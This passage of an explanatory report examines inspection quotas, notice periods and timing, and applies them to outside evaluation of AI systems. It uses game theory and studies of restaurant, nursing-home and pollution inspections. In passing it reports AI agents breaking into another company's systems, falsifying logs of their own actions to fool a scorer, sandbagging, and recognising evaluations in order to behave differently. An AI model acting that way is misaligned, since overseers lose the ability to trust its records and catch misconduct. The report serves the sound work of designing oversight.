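# Limits on inspectors' access: quotas, notice periods and how often to examine AI systems

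## What it means to limit an inspector

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers came to OpenAI to investigate how its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the first plan gave the researchers two days on site, and that the AI models helping them read the evidence were at first limited to 40 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute. OpenAI later relaxed both limits.

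Access limits are rules or contract clauses that set how often an inspector may visit, how much warning the inspector must give, how long the visit may last, and what the inspector may examine, how much of it and how deeply. Tax officials, landlords, bank supervisors and weapons inspectors all work under such limits, as do the people who test AI systems for danger. The limits spare the inspected party (the bank, firm, state or AI company under examination) cost, disruption and leaks, but they can also hide misconduct. AI adds a further difficulty because the system being inspected may change within weeks.

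### Six kinds of limit

Rental housing provides a simple example of limits on frequency and notice. In New South Wales, a landlord may inspect a rented home up to four times in any 12-month period and must give seven days' written notice each time, according to the Tenants' Union of NSW factsheet *Privacy and access*. The four-visit limit is an inspection quota, a maximum number of inspections in a given period. The seven days are the notice period, the time between telling the inspected party and starting the inspection. An inspection with no notice period is unannounced, but the inspected party can still prepare for it if the timing is predictable, such as the first Monday of every month.

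Queensland also requires seven days' notice, but landlords there may inspect no more than once every three months, according to the Residential Tenancies Authority's *General inspections*. Both rules allow about four visits a year. However, a landlord in New South Wales could make all four visits in one autumn, while a Queensland tenant who has just had a visit knows that no other routine one can follow for three months. The cadence of inspections is their frequency and spacing together.

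Polish law limits how long inspections may last. Each authority may spend no more than 12 working days in a calendar year inspecting any one of the smallest firms, and the limits are higher for larger firms. Some inspections are exempt. With those included, tax inspections of the smallest firms averaged about 14 days in 2024, according to a government answer to the Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament.

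Scope is what an inspector may look into. When the US tax authority summoned the president of the William Penn Laundry in 1963, the summons covered the records behind the laundry's 1958 and 1959 returns, but not those for other years. Depth is how far into a thing the inspector may go. A house buyer's surveyor may usually look at the walls but not open them up. Volume is how much the inspector may examine at that depth. For example, a grocer may be allowed to open twenty crates from a shipment of ten thousand before paying.

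Many of these caps can be overridden. The US tax code (govinfo) allows one inspection of a taxpayer's books for each tax year, unless the taxpayer asks for another or the Treasury gives written notice that another is necessary. Poland has tied its quota to risk since January 2026. Authorities may make a planned inspection of a low-risk firm at most once every five years and of a medium-risk firm at most once every three, but they may visit a high-risk firm as often as needed (provision reproduced by prawko.pl, 2025).

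### What an AI inspector examines

An inspector of AI systems usually examines a model, a program that has learned from data how to turn an input into an output. What it learned is stored in its weights, numbers that training repeatedly adjusts, as Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A checkpoint is a saved version of the model at one point in its training. One training run can yield many checkpoints, and a finding about one may not hold for the next. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a model can change so much during a 20-working-day evaluation that the evaluators end up having tested a version too different from the one the company releases.

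Inspectors of models mostly work by sending queries. A query is a single input, or prompt, that the model answers with an output. Models read and write text in units called tokens, and a rate limit caps how many queries or tokens an inspector may send through a model in a given time. These numbers get large because many AI systems now work as agents, which take long series of actions with little supervision. Many also write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning text before or between actions. The agent transcripts that Wijk and colleagues analysed often ran to many millions of tokens each.

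Several terms describe how deeply an evaluator can examine a model. With black-box access, the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought. With white-box access, the evaluator sees the model's internals, such as its weights and its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer), and can retrain it to find out what it can do. Charnock and colleagues place grey-box access between the two, where an evaluator might, for example, see the probability that the model gave to each possible next token. Structured access lets outsiders study a model through a controlled interface without receiving its weights.

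How much access an inspector needs depends on the question. Inputs and outputs may be enough to find out whether an application discriminates unlawfully, according to *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a report from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. They are probably not enough to estimate what a thief could do with a stolen model.

Timing is another term, because companies use models internally before releasing them and never release some at all. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release, and that Anthropic provisionally used several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 internally during late-stage training. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype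 that OpenAI did not intend to release. Inspections that start at release would never have reached it. Regulators can't easily start earlier, though. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that they cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, and that the power to demand this information presupposes the oversight they lack.

### Reasons for limits

American taxpayers got their quota on inspections because inspectors kept coming back. In 1921 Senator Penrose told the Senate of "very bitter complaints" about needless visits by tax examiners. When a colleague asked whether an inspector could, until then, look at the books as many times as he chose, Penrose replied, "And he often did so."

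The US Supreme Court retold this history in *United States v. Powell* (1964), the laundry case. The laundry's president had refused to produce the records for a second examination unless the tax authority said why it suspected fraud. A trial judge allowed the agent one hour with the books, and an appeals court then denied him any access. The Supreme Court sided with the government. It concluded that Congress had wanted low-ranking agents to get a superior's approval for any repeat inspection, and that a duty to show grounds for suspicion would force officials to litigate the subject they wanted to investigate. Taxpayers kept a narrower protection, since a court may not enforce a summons issued to harass them or to pressure them in another dispute, but they have to prove that purpose themselves. Three justices dissented and would have presumed that any examination after the normal three-year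 time limit was unnecessary.

In 1926 the Senate voted for a stricter quota, a flat maximum of two examinations of any year's tax returns. Senator Reed had argued that without a cap the government could examine the same returns again and again just by claiming fraud and writing a letter. A conference committee removed the cap.

The burden of an inspection is all the work, delay and risk it imposes on the inspected party. For AI companies, this includes staff time to oversee evaluators and the chance of a late release. Losing secrets is a larger worry. Charnock and colleagues warn that next-token probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and that evaluators who work for several companies could carry know-how from one to another. Even with only query access, outsiders can extract training data, train a rival model on the outputs, or find prompts that get past the safeguards,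 according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). Evaluations may also expose personal data, such as the records of loan applicants in a test for discrimination.

Inspectors can be a security risk too. An attacker stole an access key from METR, the evaluation group that employs two of the three OpenAI investigators, and spent its AI credits for three weeks, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. METR did not notice because it normally uses so many tokens.

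These reasons do not all support the same limits. Annoyance grows with the number of visits, so a quota helps reduce it. A leak can happen on the first visit, so a quota does very little to prevent one. Controlling how the inspector gets in does help, and Charnock and colleagues think that structured access, on-site work and accounts that expire can probably keep the risk down. There is no similar technical fix for a late release.

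### What the limits can hide

The agents in the Hugging Face case set up their main message board on July 8, and the last meaningful attack came on July 13. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An inspector who made a one-day visit on a random date each month would have had roughly one chance in five of visiting during those six days, and could still have missed the activity.

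Notice adds a second problem, because it gives the people being inspected time to clean up. A tenant with seven days' notice can patch a hole in the wall, which is harmless and arguably the purpose of the visit. But a factory can use that time to move its drums of waste, and an AI company could switch on safeguards that its staff normally leave off.

Limits on volume do less obvious harm, by making an inspector more likely to miss rare misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of tasks, independently each time, and the inspector always recognises misbehaviour. The chance that *n* queries all look clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the model misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks, an inspector with 100 queries will see nothing wrong about 90% of the time, and needs about 3,000 queries to bring that down to 5%.

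Detection takes more queries when no single answer reveals the fault. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) analyzes a gateway, a service that passes customers' queries on to AI models, which secretly sends a fraction ε of them to a different model from the one it advertises. The auditor looks for features that are more common in the substitute model's answers. If they are much more common, the number of queries the auditor needs grows in proportion to 1/ε. If they are only slightly more common, it grows in proportion to 1/ε². So when the gateway cuts the diverted share from 10% of queries to 1%, the auditor needs ten times as many queries if the difference is large and a hundred times as many if it is slight. Longer answers do not make up for fewer queries, because the evidence accumulates over separate queries.

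Auditors sometimes limit themselves. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) tested ChatGPT through its ordinary interface, spacing out queries and collecting only the minimum data needed. Its results rest on two benchmarks, one family of models and a single period of data collection, and it claims only to describe the system during that period.

Most of the debate about AI audits has been over depth of access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* makes a fair case that volume deserves as much attention, and that the two can partly be traded for each other. For example, a company that refuses to give access to a model's internals might offer more data or computing power instead.

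### Notice to the company and notice to the model

When a tax inspector gives no warning, nobody at the laundry knows about the visit in advance. In an AI inspection, both the company and the model may find out. The company learns from a letter, a contract or a request for an account. The model can recognise a test from a prompt that reads like an exam question or a computer environment that looks staged. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". The press release for the 2026 safety report, carried by the news agency AAP, warns that some models can now tell evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

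An inspector can therefore surprise the company and still give the model notice, by arriving unannounced with an obviously artificial test. Conversely, a company may know the date months ahead while the inspector's queries look to the model just like ordinary work. Rules on notice periods cover only notice to the company. The two kinds of notice are connected, though, because a company with enough warning could train its model on questions like the inspector's. Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem, data contamination, in which benchmark questions get into the training data and inflate the scores.

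### Misconduct with and without the inspector in mind

A laundry that overstates its expenses because it expects no second audit is acting strategically, meaning that its conduct depends on what it believes about the inspector. How much warning it gets and how predictable the audits are therefore matter a great deal. A bookkeeper who adds up a column wrongly would make the same mistake whether or not an inspector was coming, so surprise hardly matters and the inspector mainly needs to check enough columns.

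AI systems show both deliberate deception and plain error. The agents in the Hugging Face case worked at falsifying the records of their own actions because they believed that an automated scorer would read them, though OpenAI had not built that check. Models can also sandbag, or perform below their abilities in an evaluation, possibly to avoid further scrutiny. As for errors, Wijk and colleagues used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to help with the analysis, and one left out a large amount of data when it drafted a figure, while another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

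Those look like the bookkeeper's kind of mistake. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that took part in the attack. Although the investigators did not catch it lying, they could not rule out that some of its analysis was deliberately misleading.

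## What theory predicts about quotas, notice and random timing

When misconduct is deliberate, the inspected party chooses when to commit it, so the inspector has to choose dates with that in mind. Game theorists model this as an inspection game, in which two parties with opposed interests each act without knowing what the other will do. The earliest such model, from the Cold War, appears in Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). The inspector in this model may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons coming off an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. The agreement sets the number, and the inspector decides when to carry out the inspections.

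### One inspection in two months

*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) gives Dresher's scoring. The inspected party may break the rules at most once. It scores +1 for a violation while the inspector is away, −1 for a violation while the inspector is present, and 0 if it complies throughout. The inspector's score is the opposite. An inspector always notices a violation while present but can't detect one afterward. The inspected party sees every visit, so it knows how many are left.

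Suppose the game lasts two months and the inspector has one visit, which falls in the first month with probability *q*. A party that violates in the first month loses 1 with probability *q* and otherwise gains 1, so its expected gain is (1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q*. If the party waits and the inspector comes in the first month, the quota is used up and the party can safely violate in the second month, gaining 1. If the inspector hasn't come, the visit must fall in the second month, so the party complies and scores 0. The expected gain from waiting is therefore *q*, the probability that the visit falls in the first month.

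The inspected party will choose whichever option is worth more, so the inspector wants the better option to be worth as little as possible. It is worth least when the two are equal, 1 − 2*q* = *q*, which gives *q* = 1/3 and an expected gain of 1/3. The inspected party has to be unpredictable too. If it violates in the first month with probability 1/3, its average gain is 1/3 whatever the inspector does. With no inspections, it would gain 1.

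The inspector does better to hold the visit back two times out of three than to toss a fair coin, because the visit deters only until it happens. With a fair coin, waiting would be worth 1/2 to the inspected party.

### A quota over twelve months

Working backwards solves longer games in the same way. In a game of three months and one inspection, a party that waits through a month without a visit finds itself in the two-month game, which is worth 1/3. Setting 1 − 2*q* equal to *q* + (1 − *q*)/3 gives *q* = 1/4 and an expected gain of 1/2. For *n* periods and *m* inspections, with *m* smaller than *n*, the violator's expected gain is

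C(*n* − 1, *m*) / [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)]

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proved a more general formula that reduces to this one when there is a single violation and the penalty is as large as the gain. Two months and one inspection give 1/(1 + 2), as above. Twelve months and four inspections give 330/(1 + 12 + 66 + 220 + 495), or about 0.42.

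| Inspections allowed in 12 months | Chance of a visit in the first month | Violator's expected gain, no notice | Violator's expected gain, each visit announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.85 | 1 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.70 | 1 |
| 4 | 29% | 0.42 | 1 |
| 6 | 41% | 0.18 | 1 |

Each of the first six visits reduces the violator's gain by between 0.11 and 0.15, so a quota does not have to reach a minimum size to do some good.

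The last column covers the case where the inspector announces each visit at the start of the month, before the inspected party decides what to do. With any quota below twelve, at least one month has no visit, and the party can wait until then to violate. With eleven visits a year, a violator's expected gain is 1/4,095 if the visits are a surprise and the full 1 if they are announced.

That result is so stark because the violation fits inside one unwatched month and the violator loses nothing by waiting. A factory that dumps waste every day, by contrast, has to stop for each announced visit. The effect of a notice period depends on how long it takes to stop and clean up. Seven days are enough to repaint a wall but probably not to replace a boiler. An AI model that recognises a test needs no time to clean up, so it belongs in the last column however little warning the company had.

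### After the last permitted visit

An inspector can sometimes do better by publicly committing to the odds of a visit. Von Stengel, building on work by the game theorist Michael Maschler, considers an inspector who announces these odds and then decides at random each month, according to them, whether to visit. He assumes that a detected violation is bad for the inspector too, because it means that deterrence has failed. The best odds are the same ones the inspector would have used without the commitment, but the inspected party now complies as long as any inspections remain and violates only once the quota is used up.

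With four inspections in twelve months, the violator's 0.42 is then the probability that all four visits have happened before the last month begins. A hard quota therefore does its harm at the end of the period, when both sides know that no inspections remain. A tenant in New South Wales whose landlord has made four visits by June can expect no more in that 12-month period.

Von Stengel suggests that an agreement could instead fix an overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomising device. This would reduce the violator's expected gain. If the inspector visits each month with probability 1/3, independently of earlier visits, for an average of four visits a year, the gain is 1/3 instead of 0.42. With probability 1/2, or an average of six visits a year, it drops from 0.18 to zero. At that rate, however, the inspector would come more than six times in nearly two years out of five,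 which a quota is usually meant to prevent.

Hiding the visits has the same effect as removing the cap. Avenhaus and Krieger compare a violator who can observe inspections as they happen with one who must choose a date in advance. Under Dresher's scoring, the second violator can expect 1 − 2*m*/*n*, which again comes to 1/3 for four inspections and zero for six. They give remote surveillance as an example of inspections that the inspected party cannot observe. Another would be an AI evaluation whose queries look like an ordinary customer's.

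### When it is better to announce

Dresher's game is too pessimistic for much of what inspectors care about. It assigns no value to protecting eleven months out of twelve if the violator can move to the twelfth, but a driver who slows down for ten miles makes those ten miles safer, even if he speeds on the rest of the road.

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses speeding drivers to work out when teachers should announce what is in an exam. The police can watch only part of the road, and a driver slows down only if the risk of a fine outweighs the benefit of speeding. Suppose the police can watch 10 miles out of 100. If they keep the location secret, drivers face a 10% chance of a fine everywhere. That slows drivers along the whole road if a 5% chance is enough to deter them. If drivers need a 20% chance, secret patrols deter nobody, and the police do better to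 announce which 10 miles they are watching.

By the same reasoning, students who find learning hard will not study a whole book for a small chance that any given page comes up. Lazear advises telling them exactly what the test requires. Students who learn easily will study everything if the questions stay secret, so they learn less when the questions are announced.

The police could also take a middle course and announce that all their patrols will be somewhere within a particular 50 miles. The chance of meeting one there is 20%, and half the road becomes safe. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that intermittent bursts of heavy policing can be part of the best strategy even for police whose only aim is to minimise crime. Similarly, a regulator with too few inspectors to deter anyone when spread across all firms could pick one group, tell those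 firms they have been picked, and inspect them at unannounced times.

### Inspecting to learn and inspecting to deter

Regulators also inspect to gather information. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) presents a model in which both purposes matter. A firm's quality is high or low and changes at random, but effort makes high quality more likely. The firm earns more when the public thinks well of it. The regulator can't levy fines. It pays a fixed cost for each inspection, which reveals the firm's current quality without error, and it publishes the result. It commits to its inspection schedule in advance and wants the firm to make full effort at all times.

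If the regulator cares only about incentives, the cheapest schedule is random with a constant hazard rate, which means the chance of an inspection in the next week is the same however long ago the last one was. A firm that knows the date of the next inspection has little reason to make an effort until just before it, when it will want to look good for the inspectors. Constant odds keep the incentive just strong enough at all times, so the regulator doesn't waste inspections on periods when the firm would have behaved well anyway.

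If the regulator mainly wants information, regular inspection dates are better than random ones. Random dates sometimes fall just after an inspection, when the regulator already knows the firm's quality and would learn almost nothing from a second look. Varas and colleagues point to aircraft maintenance, where US rules require certain checks every 400 to 600 flight hours, and contrast it with restaurant hygiene, which inspectors usually check by surprise.

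When both purposes matter, the best schedule gives each firm a fixed period without inspections after its last one, which Varas and colleagues call a "holiday". The regulator then inspects some firms immediately, while the others face a constant chance of inspection from then on. The holiday ends because uncertainty about a firm's quality levels off, so waiting longer would not make the next inspection more informative. Queensland's three-month gap between rental inspections is also a fixed period without inspections, though its purpose is to give tenants some peace.

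The best timing also depends on the nature of the work. For example, an investor may fund a start-up and inspect it to check that it is working on its product. If the start-up has slacked, any inspection reveals it and the investor withdraws. The project ends when it succeeds. A start-up that slacks will not succeed, so it expects to be still running at a distant inspection and fears that inspection almost as much as an early one. A distant inspection costs the investor less on average, because a start-up that works hard may well have finished by then. Early inspections therefore add a lot of cost and little deterrence. A random schedule includes some early inspections, so the investor does best to inspect at regular intervals.

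For a guard whose work prevents accidents at a nuclear plant, random inspections are better instead. A guard who neglects the job may face an accident, and lose the job, before a distant inspection takes place. Only an inspection that might come soon does much to deter neglect, and a fixed timetable leaves long stretches when none can come. The cheapest schedule is then one in which an inspection is equally likely at any time. If inspections sometimes fail to uncover slacking, the inspector should leave a gap after each visit and randomise only after that, because two visits close together will usually give the same result. When neglect makes accidents only slightly more likely, regular dates are again better.

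Keeping AI safeguards switched on is more like guarding a plant than inventing a product, which favours random timing. But regular and random dates work equally well if slacking doesn't change the length of the project and every inspection uncovers all past slacking. For example, a company that must keep complete logs would gain nothing from knowing its inspection date a year ahead. Surprise is valuable in Dresher's game because the evidence vanishes at the end of the month. The agents in the Hugging Face case were trying to falsify the records of their own actions, so an inspector cannot assume that an AI system's logs will reveal all past slacking.

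Random schedules also require an inspector who sticks to them. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies an inspector who makes no binding promise about when it will come, and a firm that can report its own failures. The best arrangement has regular inspection cycles, which the inspector suspends while the firm is reporting that it is out of compliance. This achieves the maximum possible compliance, and randomising does not improve on it. An inspector free to choose each day will leave the decision to chance only if coming today and coming later suit it equally well, which removes the advantage of randomising. An inspector who could commit to a random schedule would still do better with one.

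### Firms that conceal

*Announced or Surprise Inspections and Oligopoly Competition* (Dechenaux and Samuel, 2019) models a market with a few competing firms. Each firm decides how much to produce and whether to comply with the rules, and a firm that doesn't comply can pay to avoid detection. In this model, whether surprise or announced inspections produce more compliance depends on the number of firms, demand and the cost of compliance. Raising the fine or inspecting more often may increase compliance over one range and reduce it over another. Market conditions matter because a firm that doesn't comply saves money on each unit it sells, and its rivals affect how many units it sells.

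The role of concealment is easier to see in a simpler model with one firm. In *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, Dechenaux and Samuel (2016) ask how large a fine should be when inspections are costly. The economist Gary Becker's traditional answer is to make the fine as large as possible and inspect rarely, since the firm cares only about the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. Dechenaux and Samuel find that this answer holds for surprise inspections but can fail for announced ones.

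Notice changes the effect of a higher fine because it changes when the firm decides whether to hide a violation. Suppose the regulator raises the fine tenfold and makes a tenth as many visits. A firm facing surprise visits has to hide its violation before it knows whether an inspector is coming, so its expected fine and its incentive to hide stay the same. A firm that gets notice can decide after it learns that an inspector is coming. The visit is then certain and the fine is ten times larger, so the firm will spend much more on hiding the violation.

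Surprise inspections can leak because somebody always knows the date. According to *Anti‐Corruption Policies for Surprise Inspections*, firms may pay informants to warn them, and then hide the evidence as if the inspector had announced the visit. The better the programme of surprise visits, the more a firm will pay for a warning. In the twelve-month game with four inspections, a violator who learns about every visit beforehand gains 1 instead of 0.42, so the information is worth up to 0.58. With six inspections, it is worth up to 0.82.

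Inspectors may also slack. *Announced vs. surprise inspections with tipping-off* (Dechenaux and Samuel, 2014) models a supervisor who would rather avoid effort and whose effort the regulator can't observe. The number of recorded inspections may therefore be a poor measure of how closely anyone looked.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

Avenhaus and Krieger, who have spent much of their careers on these models, admit that serious applications are still rare. They found none in the open literature for customs patrols, one of the most studied cases. Avenhaus, writing alone, also warns that the best timing in nuclear verification is sensitive to the assumptions. The figures for the twelve-month game are therefore best used to compare rules, and several of them change substantially under different assumptions.

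The most fragile assumption is that an inspector who is present always notices a violation. Avenhaus and Krieger solve the game for inspections that miss a violation with a fixed probability. With four inspections a year, the violator's expected gain rises from 0.42 with perfect detection to 0.53 if each inspection misses a quarter of violations, and to 0.67 if each misses half. If inspections miss more than half, the violator expects to gain even when the inspector is certain to be there. An inspector who comes every month but misses three violations in four still leaves the violator with an expected gain of 0.5. Extra visits are a poor substitute for thorough ones, so caps on the depth and duration of inspections may matter more than the quota.

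All of these figures assume that the penalty equals the gain. If the inspector can stop a violation but not punish it, four inspections leave an expected gain of 0.67. With a penalty ten times the gain, the figure is 0.01, and even a single inspection a year brings it down from 0.85 to 0.5. A heavy penalty can therefore make up for less frequent visits, but only to the extent that the violator expects to pay it. A penalty of ten times the gain that courts uphold one time in ten deters no better than a penalty equal to the gain that they always uphold. If visits are announced, the larger penalty may mostly encourage concealment.

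Dresher's model allows only one violation, which makes inspections look weaker than they are. Von Stengel allows repeated violations with different rewards, such as thefts of nuclear material that together add up to a bomb, and assumes that the game ends at the first detection. Without inspections, a party that could violate every month would gain 12 in a year. With four surprise inspections, it can expect to gain only about 1, even though it keeps the proceeds of violations it committed before it was caught. The inspector's best schedule is the same however many violations the other side plans, as long as the penalty for each is proportional to its reward, so the inspector doesn't need to know what happened in the months without a visit.

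Sometimes the harm depends on how long a violation lasts. *Imperfect inspection games over time* assumes that the inspector's loss grows steadily until detection, and allows for both missed violations and false alarms. Nuclear inspectors instead use a deadline, and an inspection after it counts as a failure even if it finds everything. To set the deadline, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, estimates how long it would take to turn each material into bomb components. Avenhaus and Krieger give estimates from seven days for metallic plutonium to one year for low-enriched uranium.

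The models also leave out the burden on the inspected party. Dresher takes the quota as given, and Varas and colleagues count only the regulator's cost of inspecting. In the twelve-month game, every additional visit up to the twelfth helps the inspector, so the game can show how much the inspector loses under a quota but not whether the quota is too low.

Finally, the violator in these games is rational, meaning that it knows the odds, works out its best reply and never misses an opportunity. If a violation happens by accident in a randomly chosen month, four visits have a one-in-three chance of coinciding with it, with or without notice, provided that nobody tidies up beforehand. An inspector often can't tell in advance whether a party is careless or calculating. When the purpose is to catch a short violation that leaves no trace, this uncertainty is a reason to use surprise. Surprise does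 no harm against a careless party, and with a quota of four it cuts a calculating violator's gain from 1 to 0.42.

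## Field studies of surprise, predictability and frequency

Most of the field evidence on surprise comes from restaurant kitchens, because health departments inspect thousands of them and publish the results. In May 2020 the health department of Maricopa County, Arizona, replaced its visits to the kitchens of hospitals, nursing homes and similar places with video calls, because their residents were especially vulnerable to COVID-19. Inspectors agreed the time of each call with the person in charge, but still visited most other food establishments unannounced. Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, used the change to measure the effect of advance notice.

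Inspecting a kitchen by video call gives the staff notice and also limits what the inspector can see. To separate these effects, Makofske tracked five violations that inspectors check with a thermometer or a test strip, such as food stored at the wrong temperature. Staff had to take these readings during the call, so the video format should not have hidden the violations, though whoever held the camera may have had some choice about which fridge to show. The study used inspections from 2018 to 2022 to compare 619 establishments that switched to video with 13,660 that did not. After allowing for changes elsewhere in the county, video inspections found 53% fewer of the five violations than earlier visits to the same kitchens had. The drop disappeared when surprise visits resumed.

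The drop more likely came from staff fixing problems shortly before the video call than from staff learning by taking their own readings, as the county had hoped. About 94% of it was already there at a kitchen's first video inspection, before the calls could have taught staff anything, and lasting lessons would have shown up at later visits.

According to the later version of Makofske's paper, video inspections found 41% fewer violations of all kinds, and the first surprise visit afterwards found 28% more than the average before the switch. (The earlier version gave 39% and 25%.) Kitchen staff had apparently relaxed once they stopped fearing a surprise. It is less certain how much of this was due to notice, because inspectors on a video call also miss things they would see in person, and staff knew that. Some of the slippage was minor, since weighting violations by severity reduces the increase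 in the earlier version from 25% to 14.5%. By the second surprise visit, violations were roughly back to their old level.

### Warnings from next door

Restaurants can also get an unintended warning when an inspector visits several in one food court on the same day, because the first inspection alerts the others. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, studied 9,545 inspections between October 2015 and March 2018 at 1,913 establishments in Los Angeles County that shared a site with others. Each establishment had at least one inspection on a day when the inspector checked no others there, and at least one on a day when the inspector checked several. The study compares each establishment with itself, so a kitchen that is always dirty does not distort the result.

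On days with a single inspection, inspectors found 7.75% more violations and 16.27% more major ones than on days with more than one. Major violations were rare, so the second increase amounts to roughly one extra major violation for every 36 inspections. The county recorded the date of each inspection but not the time, so the comparison group includes the first establishment visited on each busy day, which had no warning either. The true effect of a warning is therefore probably larger than these figures.

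Las Vegas records when each inspection starts. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) found that restaurants there received 21% more demerits when they were inspected first than when the inspector had already checked a neighbour. The study covers 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants and adjusts for the inspector and the hour of the day. The order of inspections was not random in either city. Inspectors might have gone first to the kitchens they expected to be worst, although Makofske's checks found little sign of this.

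### Unannounced but predictable

Unannounced inspections can still be predictable. US nursing homes must receive an unannounced inspection at least every 15 months and about once a year on average, and 74% of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. A home that has just been inspected can be almost sure that it won't face another routine inspection for about eight months. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) also found some predictability in US inspections of mines, public housing and drug factories.

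Most studies of inspections have data on conduct only from when an inspector is present. Nursing homes, however, report their daily staffing from payroll records. Gandhi and colleagues built an index of effort from several staffing measures and the use of physical restraints and antipsychotic drugs, which homes sometimes use to subdue patients. They then compared each home's effort with its own effort in the middle of its inspection cycle, when it had little reason to expect an inspector.

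Effort jumps during the inspection, when homes bring in extra staff for about four days. It stays somewhat raised for about 20 weeks, while inspectors may return to check that the home has fixed its faults, and then levels off. It climbs again as the next inspection becomes likely. This climb starts earlier in states with shorter inspection cycles, which is good evidence that homes are responding to the risk of inspection and not to something else that varies over a year.

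Patients' survival follows the same pattern. Patients are more likely to survive the next four weeks when effort is high, and a one-standard-deviation increase in effort goes with 5.4% lower mortality. Seasonal swings in effort are much smaller than one standard deviation, so the changes in survival are small too. Most of the effect comes from patients in their first 90 days, many of whom are recovering from a hospital stay. Gandhi and colleagues checked whether homes were admitting healthier people before inspections, and found no detectable change in survival rates predicted from patients' medical histories. The pattern also holds over follow-up periods of up to a year, so the extra effort does more than delay deaths by a few weeks.

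### What random dates might achieve

No regulator has put nursing homes on a random schedule, so Gandhi and colleagues built a model to estimate what would happen. Each week, a home in the model chooses how much effort to make. Effort costs money, the cost rises faster than the effort, and abrupt changes cost extra. The home's performance at an inspection depends on a running stock of effort, which is three-quarters this week's effort and one-quarter last week's stock:

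*stock this week* = 0.75 × *effort this week* + 0.25 × *stock last week*

At the end of each week an inspector may come, with a probability that depends on the time since the last visit. If one does, a home with a higher stock can expect fewer citations, and a new cycle begins. The stock fades so quickly that a home that cares only about passing gains almost nothing from work done six months before an inspection.

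The model also tracks what the regulator knows. About 47% of the variation in quality comes from lasting differences between homes, which the regulator is assumed to learn over time. The rest fades by about 5% a week, so half of any temporary change is gone after roughly three months. An inspection reveals most of a home's current quality, but that knowledge goes out of date long before the next visit.

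Gandhi and colleagues estimated the costs of effort that best reproduce the observed cycle, then changed the inspection schedule in the model. The table compares the results with having no inspections. "Information" is the share of the variation in quality that the regulator's knowledge accounts for in an average week.

| Timing of inspections | Lives saved a year at today's frequency | Lives saved a year with 25% more inspections | Information at today's frequency |
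|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 886 | 1,112 | 56.3% |
| Equal chance every week | 978 | 1,225 | 54.8% |
| Fixed date | 771 | 973 | 56.3% |

Making inspections unpredictable would save about 92 more lives a year, the same gain as carrying out 10% more inspections, because effort rises less than proportionally with the risk of inspection. A home that faces a risk of about 2% every week works moderately hard all year. One that faces no risk for eight months and a high risk afterwards works hard only at the end, when extra effort is most burdensome.

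In the theoretical models, random inspection dates were better for incentives and regular dates were better for information. The estimates are consistent with this, but regular dates give the regulator very little extra information, because by the middle of a cycle its knowledge of the temporary part of quality is already out of date.

The 10% figure comes from a simulation, and the paper's first version put it at 12%. It assumes that homes would respond to a constant risk of inspection, which they have never faced, in the way estimated from their response to a rising risk. The model also assumes that homes don't change their conduct during the weeks when inspectors may return, and it counts only the effort they make in anticipation of inspections, not the faults that inspections correct. I would not read much into the exact number of lives, but the direction of the effect is easier to trust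 because homes visibly do less when they think an inspection is unlikely.

Some US air pollution monitors run only every sixth day, on a public schedule that makes the dates fully predictable. Satellite measurements near these monitors show 1.6% less pollution on monitored days than on other days, according to a 2021 study by Eric Zou that Makofske summarises. After some of the monitors closed, pollution rose on the days they would have run and changed little on other days.

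### While the inspectors are in the building

Even when an inspection is unannounced, staff know they are being inspected once the inspectors arrive, and a nursing home inspection lasts about five days. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied unannounced visits to US hospitals by accreditors, which certify that hospitals meet quality standards. They compared older patients admitted in the week of a visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and after it. About 7.0% of patients admitted during a visit died within 30 days, compared with 7.2% of the others. The difference is small, and the study does not establish what staff did differently, but it suggests that hospitals perform slightly better than usual while accreditors are there, even when the accreditors arrive without warning.

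Inspection results can still be useful for comparison even if everyone improves for the inspector. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, conclude that because nursing homes respond strategically, inspection ratings are unlikely to show how good a home is in absolute terms, but that they predict which homes are better than others. The ratings are therefore more useful to a family choosing a home than to a regulator who needs to know whether any home falls below a minimum.

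### Announced visits that did well

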